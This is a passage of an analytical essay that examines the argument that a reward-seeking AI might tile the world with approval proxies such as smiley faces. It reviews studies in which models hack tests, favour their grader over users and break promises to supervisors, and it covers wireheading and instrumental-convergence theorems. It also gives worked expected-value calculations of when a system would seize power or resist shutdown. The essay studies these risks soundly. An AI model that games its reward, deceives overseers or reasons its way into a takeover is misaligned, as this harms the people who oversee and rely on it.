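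The researchers then changed the training prompt to tell the model that hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked nearly all the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. It used the same kind of tricks and got the same kind of reward in both cases, so the reward alone did not determine what it learned about how to behave elsewhere. That also depended on whether the prompt presented the tricks as cheating.

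Two later studies bear on how general this is. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* follows a similar procedure on competition programming problems deliberately made easy to hack, and reports that the hacking spread to some other misbehaviour. In OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya ran some of Anthropic's tests on a version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and found no misaligned behaviour. That version had rarely succeeded in hacking its training tasks, so it lacked the experience that seems to have made Anthropic's model misaligned.

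### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct evidence on premise 1 comes from a July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. A model whose goal is to please its grader can behave just like one whose goal is to help, so Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether the models' behaviour changed too.

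Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on its own set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the automatic code grader favors one style and users prefer another. The other set reverses these preferences. A model whose goal is to satisfy users should follow the users' supposed preference in both cases, while one whose goal is a high score should follow the grader's. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behaved, because a model might simply imitate examples of behavior.

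The researchers had to set the parties against each other because, in early trials that changed beliefs about one party at a time, models assumed the others would want the same thing. They checked the improved method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right one, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training.

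They then tested four saved versions of o3 from different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Preferences changed much less when the grader was not one of the two parties, which makes it unlikely that later versions had merely become better at absorbing the documents.

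One task required the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the work. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| What the documents told the model | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

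The late version's behavior fits a model that tries to do what its grader rewards. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the work undone, even though it also believed that the leadership wanted the work finished. It therefore can't simply have wanted to finish its tasks, and a fixed attachment to honesty can't explain the 87%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

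Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to alter the tests. In the style experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, switching the grader's preference changed how often the model used the style by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. With Kimi K2.5, the effect grew much less, from 2 points to 15. The documents hadn't mentioned the hacks, so the models seem to have learned something broader than the hacks themselves.

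These experiments mostly used short programming tasks, and the o3 results come from a single training run. The grader in the documents was an automatic code checker. Its score is a proxy for good work but not obviously for human approval, and a model that follows such a grader might not treat a person's smile the same way.

### Is the grader's approval an end in itself?

Sensitivity to a grader isn't enough to establish Premise 1. An employee who does whatever the boss likes may want the boss's approval, or may only want to keep the job. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether approval is its goal or only a means to another goal, because their method can't distinguish the two.

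Reading a model's reasoning does not settle the question either. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 reasoned increasingly about how it might be graded or monitored during its capabilities training, though it did so when behaving well as well as badly. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, the share of runs with such reasoning fell from 54.9% at the end of that training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The released model may have acquired better motives, or it may have stopped verbalising its thoughts about the grader.

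Other motives would look much the same. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also support related aims, such as having influence after deployment. A model that wanted to be deployed would try to please its graders as long as they helped decide which model the developers used. After that, it would have no use for their approval and no reason to fill a galaxy with artificial approvers.

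A model may also have no such aim. *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes*, a 2026 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes left over from past rewards. Its example is Claude Opus, which presents unfinished work as a success, readily accepts that a particular user hates this, and then does it again. If it were pursuing that user's approval, it ought to stop. A co-author of the OpenAI study replied in the comments that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants, and pointed to the experiments on changed beliefs. Nostalgebraist already accepted that, but thought the behaviour depended on the setting and was less typical of ordinary use.

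Another commenter suggested that a model can easily guess what a simple programming test rewards, and so learns to aim at it. Guessing is harder when training uses realistic requests and more complicated grading, and doing what the user wants may then be the easiest way to score well. On this account, one company's training could push the same model towards a high score in some settings and towards what people want in others.

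In 2022 Turner thought that a system would develop other goals before it knew what reward was. He has since changed his mind about this, because language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins and so can already have thoughts about it for training to strengthen. He now considers a reward-seeking system more likely than he did, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one. He would count himself wrong if such training produced a system that, in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks, chose reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward, and that also tried to influence the reward signal itself. In the promise experiment, the late version of o3 gave up its task to satisfy the grader, but it did not try to take control of the grader.

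Even a system that wanted reward for its own sake might want it only for its current *episode*, meaning a single run of a task. Carlsmith, who has written about AI systems that fake good behaviour, thinks such a system would plausibly try to seize control of the reward process if that raised its reward for the episode. But *Are AIs More Likely to Pursue On-Episode or Beyond-Episode Reward?* points out that it would have to take over before the episode ended or get help from copies of itself in other episodes. It would also lose nothing by its own standards if its developers never used it again. Premise 1 would be true of this system, but it would have much less reason to spend years collecting resources than a system that wanted as much approval as possible over all time.

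The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than premise 1: reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend increasingly on what it thinks its grader rewards. Researchers have built a model that pursues reward models' approval in general, but nobody has shown that ordinary training produces a system that values approval for its own sake and keeps that objective when no grader is present. *11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward Seeking*, by the researchers behind the July study, describes two ways to look for conditions like these in a model. Researchers can try to read them from its internal workings, or they can change what it believes about its oversight, as the o3 experiments did, and observe what it does when it thinks nobody is grading it.

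## What would the system build?

Suppose a system did come to value approval for its own sake and kept that objective when no grader was present. Premise 2 says that some artefact would then score better, for its cost, than the approval of the people its designers had in mind. Writers on the scenario have proposed very different artefacts, largely because they imagined different proxies:

| What the proxy counts | What a maximiser might produce | What is still genuine |
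|---|---|---|
| An outward sign of happiness | Molecular smiley faces, tiny mannequins | Only the shape or the movement |
| An approving message or a recorded score | Loudspeakers that play praise, invented ratings, a seized score register | Only the message or the number |
| The condition of living people | Fixed smiles, drugs, electrodes, people whom the system has made easier to please | The people, and perhaps their feelings |
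| Approval from any being that counts as a person | New creatures that approve of everything | The approval, though it comes from somebody else |

Premise 2 is a claim about the relative amounts of resources that different options require. People have made molecular smiley faces, so there is enough published data to estimate how much matter they require.

### How many smiley faces weigh as much as a person?

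Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology described the method in *Folding DNA to Create Nanoscale Shapes and Patterns*, which *Nature* published in 2006. He mixed the single-stranded DNA of a virus, 7,249 bases long, with more than 200 short strands. Each short strand sticks to separate places on the long one and pulls them together, so the long strand folds into the shape the designer planned. One of Rothemund's shapes was a smiley face about 100 nanometres across.

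If the short strands pair with the whole of the long one, a smiley contains about 14,500 nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA. A nucleotide weighs about 330 daltons on average, and a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom. The mass of one smiley is therefore

14,500 × 330 ≈ 4.8 million daltons ≈ 8 × 10⁻²¹ kg

A human body of 70 kg has the same mass as about 9 × 10²¹ of these smileys, or nine billion trillion. An actual body could supply only enough material for about 9 × 10²⁰, because phosphorus would run out first. Phosphorus makes up about 9% of DNA by mass but only about 1% of a person.

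Someone who smiles 50 times a day for 80 years produces about 1.5 million smiles. If a recogniser gives a smiley the same single point as a sincere smile, turning the matter in one person into smileys would earn about 600 trillion times as many points as that person's lifetime of smiles. Making smileys also takes energy, equipment and time, but these requirements would have to be enormous to reverse the comparison.

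Rothemund's smileys are smaller than the wavelength of visible light, so an ordinary camera can't capture them, and he used a microscope that traces a surface with a very fine tip. A system whose score depends on camera images would gain nothing by making them. Making them would raise the score only if it depended on the system's estimate of how many smiles exist in the world, whether or not a camera records them.

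A stricter recogniser also increases the material needed for each proxy. Yudkowsky suggested tiny mannequins in 2003 in response to a proposal to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and a DNA smiley has no voice or body. Suppose the smallest acceptable mannequin is a millimetre tall and as dense as a person 1.7 metres tall. It would have about one five-billionth of the person's volume, so the same mass would make about five billion mannequins. That is far fewer than the number of smileys, but still enough to support premise 2 if the recogniser accepts each mannequin as a happy person.

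### Messages, scores and wireheading

If the score depends on images from a camera that can't see molecules, the system could still hold a picture of a smiling face in front of the lens or send false images down the cable. The loudspeakers that Yudkowsky imagined in 2006 do the same for spoken approval. A system whose goal is five-star ratings could write them into the database without involving any customers.

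The last step is to change the recorded score directly. *Wireheading* means taking control of the signal that records success instead of doing what it was meant to record. The name comes from the idea of running a wire into the brain's pleasure centres. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send a current into electrodes in their own brains.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied an artificial version in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined an agent with a "delusion box", a device that lets it change what it observes, including its reward, before receiving it. They argued that an agent built to maximise reward would use the box, since a false observation of high reward counts as much to it as a true one.

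Whether a system would wirehead depends on what it predicts when it compares plans. Imagine two machines connected to the same smile counter, which either machine could set to a billion. Machine A ranks plans by the number it predicts the counter will show, so it sets the counter to a billion. Machine B ranks plans by how many smiles it predicts there will be, using its current concept of a smile. It predicts that tampering would break the counter without producing more smiles, so it does not rank that plan higher.

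Only Machine B might fill a galaxy with smiley faces, because Machine A no longer needs faces once it controls the counter. Machine A might still protect the counter, or make the number larger if the hardware allows, but those projects are different from making faces. A prediction of wireheading therefore conflicts with the original scenario, even though both begin with a system that pursues a proxy. Premise 2 is very easy to satisfy for Machine A, because changing a number in a computer's memory takes almost no resources compared with pleasing anyone.

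### People altered to approve

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed several such failures in *Superintelligence* (2014). He called them *perverse instantiation*, in which a superintelligence satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it.

In Bostrom's example, the programmers first tell the machine to make people smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into permanent smiles. They then forbid it to interfere with the muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When they ask it instead to make people happy, it implants electrodes in their pleasure centres. Each new instruction blocks the previous method but leaves another that is easier than making people's lives go well. These are illustrations, and Bostrom doesn't estimate the resources each option would take. But a machine with the necessary skill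 could plausibly use fewer resources to install a brain implant than to supply decades of health, friendship and interesting work.

Electrodes are harder to dismiss as fake happiness than smiley faces are, because people who have them might really feel pleasure. Robin Lee Powell, who joined the 2006 mailing-list argument between Hibbard and Yudkowsky, thought this defeated Hibbard's improved design, because a machine that wanted people to be happy would find their pleasure centres and leave them switched on.

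Hibbard answered that there is more than one kind of happiness. He cited a review by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci that distinguishes *hedonic* well-being (roughly, pleasure) from *eudaimonic* well-being (closer to living a full life). His machine would look for "expression of long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure". Powell replied that the machine could just as well switch on the "satisfaction centers". He said he wouldn't do this to people because he cared about what they said they wanted, whereas Hibbard's machine aimed only to make them happy. Hibbard answered that most people would not recognise long-term satisfaction in someone with a permanently stimulated brain. He wrote that they look for activity, love, meaningful work and intelligent conversation, and that the machine would apply the same criteria. It would also take account of what people say,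 since that is part of how they express their emotions.

Hibbard's answer works against the electrodes. Someone lying blissfully in bed shows few of the signs on his list, so the machine would get a poor score. His answer works less well against subtler changes. The machine could let people keep their jobs, friends and conversations but alter them to find any job meaningful and any company delightful. They would show all the signs and be much easier to satisfy.

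In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (September 2012), Hibbard conceded that his machine would get as much reinforcement as it could by changing people to make them easier to satisfy. He treated this as a case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter had described in a 2005 book and Daniel Dewey in a 2011 paper. He also said that a newer paper of his had replaced the idea he proposed in 2001, 2004 and 2008.

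Hibbard still rejected the claim that the machine would tile the galaxy with smiling faces, and thought that admitting his real error had made the claim moot. He has a point about the faces, because a molecular smiley would not raise the score of a machine that truly recognises long-term satisfaction. But the altered humans play the same role in the argument as the smileys, because they too give the machine a higher score for less work. Hibbard's concession therefore supports premise 2, which he had more reason than anyone to resist.

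Hibbard's plan to have the machine keep relearning what human happiness looks like would run into a problem once the machine had altered people. It would then be learning from the people it had altered, and their answers would confirm that it had done well.

### Beings made to approve

An AI system could create new beings to approve of it instead of using existing people. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI companies race ahead and the resulting systems take over. By 2035 the Earth's surface holds datacentres, laboratories, particle colliders and bioengineered creatures that resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves. The creatures sit in something like an office all day, look at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approve of everything.

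Elsewhere in the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how a system might come to want such a thing. Training rewards a model for impressing and flattering people, because this is useful in many tasks. At first the model reasons that flattery will help it be a good assistant. That reasoning uses computation and sometimes gets in the way, so further training gradually removes it. The model still tries to impress people, but now as an end in itself. Such a system might well find an office full of enthusiastic reviewers satisfying.

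The creatures are a small part of the story, however, because the fictional Agent-4 is mainly interested in research. A later system, Consensus-1, kills the remaining humans because they obstruct the spread of factories and solar panels, not to make room for the creatures. Kokotajlo and colleagues also say they are very uncertain what goals such systems would have, and chose one possibility to be concrete. The ending gives a good example of an artefact that satisfies a drive for approval, but it doesn't describe a world turned over to making such artefacts.

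Unlike a smiley face or a loudspeaker, a being that a machine has designed to approve might approve sincerely. In that case, even a recogniser that detected sincere approval perfectly would accept it. To exclude such beings, the objective would have to specify whose approval counts, and perhaps rule out approval from anyone the machine had created to give it.

Hibbard's 2008 objective required a machine to "value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds", and new minds would presumably qualify. Averaging, which he had suggested in 2006, removes the gain from simply adding minds, but it still rewards adding minds that are happier than the average. If eight billion people have an average satisfaction of 6 out of 10 and the machine creates 72 billion beings who are always at 10, the average rises to 9.6, even though nobody who was already alive is better off.

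Yudkowsky and Soares use an invented chatbot called Mink to make a related argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, summarises its story in *Book Review* (2025). Mink's makers train it to maximise how much users engage with it, and it becomes superintelligent. In the simplest version, it keeps humans in cages and makes them chat all day while expressing constant delight. The other versions each add a complication:

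- Mink prefers synthetic partners, so it kills everyone and talks to AIs that it has designed to be perfectly engaged and delighted.
- Certain strange inputs excite its engagement detector more than any real conversation, so it has other AIs send it nonsense such as "SoLiDgOldMaGiKaRp".
- It turns out to prefer angry partners to happy ones.

Only some of these scenarios involve approval. The caged humans and the synthetic partners both supply signs of delight with fewer resources than delighting people honestly would take. The nonsense string scores well without resembling approval. With the angry partners, premise 1 is false, because Mink's goals no longer resemble what its makers rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real system to have many complications of various sizes, so the variants aren't forecasts of any particular artefact.

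Critics have questioned the story's value as evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) says that the chapter spends more than 1,400 words on Mink and its makers but offers effectively no empirical research showing that current training gives AIs fundamentally alien motives. Nina Panickssery, responding to Alexander's review, found it simplistic that Mink adopts its makers' target so perfectly. *A Review of Nina Panickssery's Review* replies that Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as a simple "fairytale" to argue that things go badly even in a simple world, and that extra complexity wouldn't make it safer.

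A complex mixture of drives could help in some cases. A chatbot with such a mixture might become attached to the particular people it had been talking to, and a synthetic partner would then be a poor substitute. Barnett and colleagues are right that the fairytale gives no evidence about how often training produces one mixture or another. It is more useful as a list of possibilities that an engagement score doesn't rule out.

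### What does the top-scoring object look like?

People invented all these artefacts by asking what could satisfy a description, such as "smiles" or "delighted users". A learned recogniser contains no such description, so its highest-scoring object might look like an ordinary happy person or like nothing anyone has imagined.

In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-risk Case* (2022), Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, gave a reason to expect the system to build something ordinary. She pointed out that AI systems had learned to generate realistic pictures of human faces, even though faces are complicated and a small error in learning them could in principle have produced people without noses. If machines can learn faces this accurately from examples, they might also learn human values well enough that the remaining errors wouldn't be disastrous.

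The usual reply is that generating a typical face differs from maximising a score for being a face. An image generator samples, producing pictures roughly as often as similar ones occur in its training data, so most of its pictures are ordinary. A maximiser searches every image it can reach for the one with the highest score. The training data provide very little information about most of those images, and the highest-scoring one could be an image that the recogniser has mistakenly scored far too highly.

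The reply needs a qualification, because many well-known artificial portraits came from a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network makes pictures and another is trained to tell them from real photographs. The first network is trained to score well with this recogniser. It produces realistic faces because the recogniser keeps learning too, so any particular trick soon stops working. This gives some support to Hibbard's idea of a recogniser that never stops learning, but much less reassurance about one that stays fixed while a stronger system searches for its mistakes.

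In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that a fixed image classifier would label with high confidence. One of their methods, which imitated evolution, started with random images, kept the ones that the classifier most confidently placed in some category, altered them slightly and repeated the process. Some of the results looked to people like static or abstract patterns, yet the classifier was more than 99% confident that they showed familiar objects. The researchers then retrained classifiers with such images as a separate category. This made new fooling images harder to find for photograph classifiers, but the method kept finding them for handwritten-digit classifiers.

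Those classifiers are old, and later work gives Grace more support. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues used a classifier trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images. When they altered pictures to raise its score, recognisable objects appeared. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), Stanislav Fort and Jonathan Whitaker got natural-looking pictures from an existing image-recognition model without retraining it. They adjusted each picture at many levels of detail at once, from a single block of colour to the full resolution.

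So the static in the earlier experiments was partly a result of how the researchers searched. But Fort and Whitaker chose a search that favours natural pictures because they wanted natural pictures. A system that maximised only the score would have no reason to use such a search if static scored higher.

A more capable recogniser can have a different weakness. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kevin Black, Michael Janner and colleagues trained an image generator to draw a given number of animals, and used a model that processes both pictures and text to score the results. The generator learned to make recognisable pictures that had the wrong number of animals but included writing that roughly resembled the right number, and the scoring model accepted them.

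Yudkowsky and Soares cite the alien behaviour of current AIs when people feed them prompts chosen to defeat their safeguards. Barnett and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about future systems from such failures, because they see no reason to expect a superintelligent AI to operate in an environment that selects its inputs adversarially. This is a good answer for a system that only responds to what its users send. But a maximiser selects the inputs itself. If it searches for whatever its recogniser scores highest, it will find the recogniser's mistakes without an attacker's help.

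In *JDP Reviews IABIED* and the comments below it, the pseudonymous writer jdp (2025) made a similar argument about systems that combine a learned judge with a planner. If the judge gives its highest score to a weird string, the planner's search will move towards that string. jdp said that real reward models make this kind of error, but gave no data. Panickssery objected that Yudkowsky and Soares had picked out a few oddities, such as *glitch tokens* (strings that make a language model behave erratically). She thought these were very weak evidence, given how often today's fairly general AIs don't do anything weird or maximising.

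Her objection is mainly about whether real systems search in this way, which concerns premises 1 and 4. If a system does, and its recogniser stays fixed, the image experiments make premise 2 likely. They also suggest that the smiley face is too tidy an example, because a person designed it to look like a smile to other people, while the object that a flawed recogniser scores highest might mean nothing to anyone. Making the recogniser more robust would rule out the static and leave realistic faces, but a realistic face can still be a picture or a mannequin, and either may take fewer resources than making someone happy.

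## Why would it need large amounts of matter and energy?

If a picture or a mannequin takes fewer resources than a happy person, a system could make many of them from what it already has. Under premise 3, more matter and energy would still keep raising its score. Under premise 4, the system plans over outcomes and can get those resources.

The system could use resources as raw material for the artefacts, since making more smileys eventually takes more matter. It could also use them to build defences, spare parts or computers for planning. Taylor et al. (2016) quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who expected a capable system to acquire resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task".

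A system whose goal requires very little raw material might still want a lot of resources. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a superintelligence that only wants to keep a single button pressed. Pressing the button takes almost no matter, but keeping it pressed for a billion years might take guards, repairs and a reliable supply of energy.

### Four kinds of objective

How much a system would want depends on how its objective adds things up:

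| What the objective scores | Example | What more resources add |
|---|---|---|
| A count without limit | Every accepted smile that ever exists | Another smile for each additional unit |
| A score with a ceiling | Accepted smiles, up to a thousand | Nothing after the thousandth smile |
| The probability that a score stays at its ceiling | The chance that a thousand smiles last a billion years | Smaller and smaller reductions in the risk of failure |
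| A sum that discounts the future or ends with the episode | Smiles today, with later ones counting for less | Only what arrives soon enough |

Even if its score has a maximum, a planner may still seek more resources, because it is rarely certain that it has reached the maximum or will stay there. If the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected score is the probability of success, which more resources might raise.

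Suppose each unit of defence cuts the chance of failure to a tenth of what it was. One unit leaves a 10% chance, two leave 1%, and five leave 0.001%. A maximiser would take a sixth unit if doing so had no downside by its own standards. But suppose each unit it takes carries a 0.01% chance that people catch it and shut it down. The fourth unit is still worth taking, because it raises the chance of success by about 0.09 percentage points. The fifth would add only 0.009 points, which is less than the risk, so the system stops at four. The same small risk would hardly deter a system that counted smiles without limit.

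Discounting future rewards does not reliably limit a system's appetite for resources. If a smile counts for 1% less with each day's delay, a smile a year from now is worth about 2.6% of a smile today, and one in ten years is worth about 10⁻¹⁶. At that discount, a system that could earn 100 smiles a day for ever by helping people would value them all at 10,000 smiles today. A plan that earned nothing for ten years and then produced 10²⁰ smileys, each counted as a smile, would be worth about 11,700. A large enough prize can outweigh a steep discount if the number of smiles has no limit. If no day can count for more than 100 smiles, the system gains nothing by waiting ten years for a bigger factory.

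An objective confined to one episode gives no weight to anything later, so the AI would benefit from taking more resources only if they helped it meet that objective before the episode ended.

### A gamble on taking power

Taking resources that people control usually involves some risk. Imagine a system whose score can't exceed 1 and which already expects 0.95 if it leaves people in charge. It could instead try to seize power, with a 90% chance of success. Success would give it the full score of 1, and failure would give it 0 because people would shut it down. Its expected score from trying is

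0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

That is less than 0.95, so a system that maximises its expected score would leave people in charge. It would try to take charge only if its chance of success were above 95%.

Given the same choice, a system that counts smiles without limit expects a million smiles if it keeps helping people and 10²⁰ if it takes over. At a 90% chance of success, trying to take over has an expected value of 9 × 10¹⁹ smiles. The system would try even if the chance were one in ten trillion, since the expected value would still be ten million smiles.

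A ceiling helps only if the system can get close to it with modest resources. Let the score for n smiles be n/(n + N), where N is the number of smiles that earns half the top score. This score never quite reaches 1, however many smiles there are. The table shows how the value of N changes the choice for a system that can earn a million smiles honestly or 10²⁰ by taking over:

| Smiles needed for half the top score (N) | Score from a million honest smiles | Chance of success needed to make a takeover worthwhile |
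|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | More than 99.9% |
| 1 million | 0.5 | More than 50% |
| 1 trillion | 0.000001 | More than about one in a million |

All three objectives have an upper limit, but the one in the last row is almost the same as an unlimited count for any number of smiles that people could supply.

A mixture of drives can also undo the protection. Suppose the system in the first gamble also gets a billionth of a point for every smile, with no limit. The 10²⁰ smiles it could make after taking over would add a hundred billion points, so it would try to take over. A system with many satiable drives and one weak insatiable drive could therefore have an insatiable objective overall.

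The result also depends on what the system expects from people. If its developers are about to replace it, leaving them in charge might be worth 0.2 instead of 0.95, so the 90% gamble would look attractive even with a low ceiling.

### Why different goals might lead to the same means

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early general argument that AI systems would seek resources. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

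In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro described a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play any more games once somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because more of these would help with almost any goal. Unless its goal rules out harming others, it doesn't care whom it hurts in getting them. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, lists ways a system might take what others have: "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

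Omohundro expected self-improving systems to become maximisers of expected utility, because other systems could exploit them if their preferences were inconsistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. But consistent preferences don't require an unlimited goal. A robot whose goal is to win a hundred games and then stop has preferences as consistent as those of one whose goal is to win as many as it can.

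In the standard statement of the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom (2012) wrote that some instrumental values would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that these values would be useful from the claim that agents would pursue them. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

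Thorstad adds that even the second claim is too weak to support a prediction of catastrophe. Most people pursue some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about nation-states. A state can seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

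These examples work well against the claim that almost any capable AI would try to take over, but less well against the argument about the smile counter. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has other goals, whereas under premise 5 the smile counter has no other goal strong enough to stop it. But his point about degree also applies to premise 3, because a system could find a larger computer useful without having any use for a galaxy.

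### When taking more is the best plan

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of when an agent would take resources from a place it doesn't care about. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and the resources it holds determine which actions are available. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total.

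An agent is *indifferent* to a region if no change in that region affects its utility. A *cheap lunch* is a plan that returns at least as many resources as it uses. For example, building solar panels takes energy, but the panels later generate more energy than that.

Let u be the highest utility the agent can get elsewhere without any resources from the region, and let u′ be what it can get elsewhere with resources that a cheap lunch in the region supplies. If the agent is indifferent to the region and u′ is greater than u, every optimal plan takes resources from it. A second theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. Let Δ be the difference between the best and worst states of the region by the agent's own standards. Every optimal plan still takes resources if

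u′ > u + Δ

Suppose the agent can get 100 points elsewhere without touching the region that people live in, and what happens in that region can change its score by at most 10 points. If the region's resources would raise the total elsewhere to 150, the agent takes them even though it cares what happens there, because the 50-point gain is larger than anything it could lose in the region. If they would raise the total only to 105, the theorem doesn't apply.

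The paper includes a toy world made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which leaves the bit permanently disordered, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose its own region has four 0s, it gets a point for each 1 there, and the four bits in a second region don't affect its score. Using only its own region, it can burn two bits and use the energy to change the other two, for a score of 2. It therefore burns all four bits in the second region instead, which gives it enough energy to change all four of its own and score 4.

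If its score couldn't exceed 2, the two plans would be equally good. The agent would have no reason to burn the second region, but also no reason to leave it alone. Another theorem in the paper describes this situation, in which at least one optimal plan takes resources even though the agent doesn't need to. A very small drawback or risk could then decide which plan it chooses.

The model leaves out the kind of risk that decided the earlier gamble. The result of every action is certain, so the agent never endangers what it has by taking more. The model also assumes that the agent finds the best plan, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this may have little bearing on the plans more limited programs would find. They describe their theorems as mathematically easy and say they are meant to make Omohundro's reasoning precise.

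In the model, an agent that can use the resources of both space and Earth will take both, unless it would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's. This answers the objection that a powerful AI would leave people alone because space contains far more energy than Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite figures showing that a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and that its plants and other living matter hold about a hundred million. The same reasoning applies to trade, which other writers had expected to keep AI systems peaceful. The agent trades with people as long as trade brings it more than force would.

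### What "most reward functions" means

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a more general result about *Markov decision processes*, which are models made of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A *reward function* gives each state a number, its reward. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

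In a simple example, an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, somebody shuts it down and it stays in that state forever. If it goes right, it can choose between two other states and stay in either. The three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent maximizes its average reward in the long run. There are six ways to assign the rewards. The shutdown state gets the 3 in two of them, so going right is optimal in the other four. If the right path led to a hundred states and all the rewards were different, going right would be optimal for 100 out of every 101 reward functions.

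In Turner and colleagues' theorem, "most reward functions" roughly means most of the functions produced by taking any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. If one set of final outcomes contains a copy of another set, the larger set is optimal for at least as many of these shuffled functions as the smaller one. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of possible outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even if they don't resemble the game's own score.

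"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent can do from there. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state can expect 1/2, because it has only one state to stay in. An agent that can choose between two states can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Power also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If it cares only about the next state, having more options later doesn't add to its power.

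When rewards have a ceiling, several outcomes can tie for the top score, which shuffling three distinct rewards does not show. Suppose two of the three final states earn the top score of 1 and the other earns 0. There are three ways to arrange these scores. In two of them, the shutdown state and one of the states on the right both score 1, so the agent loses nothing by going left. It has a reason to avoid shutdown only in the third, where shutdown scores 0. The theorem still holds because going right is never worse, but an agent that many outcomes would fully satisfy less often has a reason to seek more options.

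You can't infer what a particular system will do from a count of shuffled reward functions. Turner and colleagues point out that some of these functions may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. The post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* describes the result as a regularity across goals and doesn't claim to tell an agent when seeking power would serve its own goal. Since the smile counter's objective is already known, it is better to ask directly whether more matter means more smiles than how a system with a random objective would behave.

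It also remains unproved that agents that keep their options open will take other people's resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for agents that look far ahead tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense disempowers anyone else. Their proofs cover optimal policies in finite worlds, whereas learned policies are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks the agent can't observe all the relevant facts.

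### Random desires and rankings of power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its desires. These results support part of Bostrom's list of convergent goals. Gallow did not find that random desires make an agent more likely than not to acquire resources.

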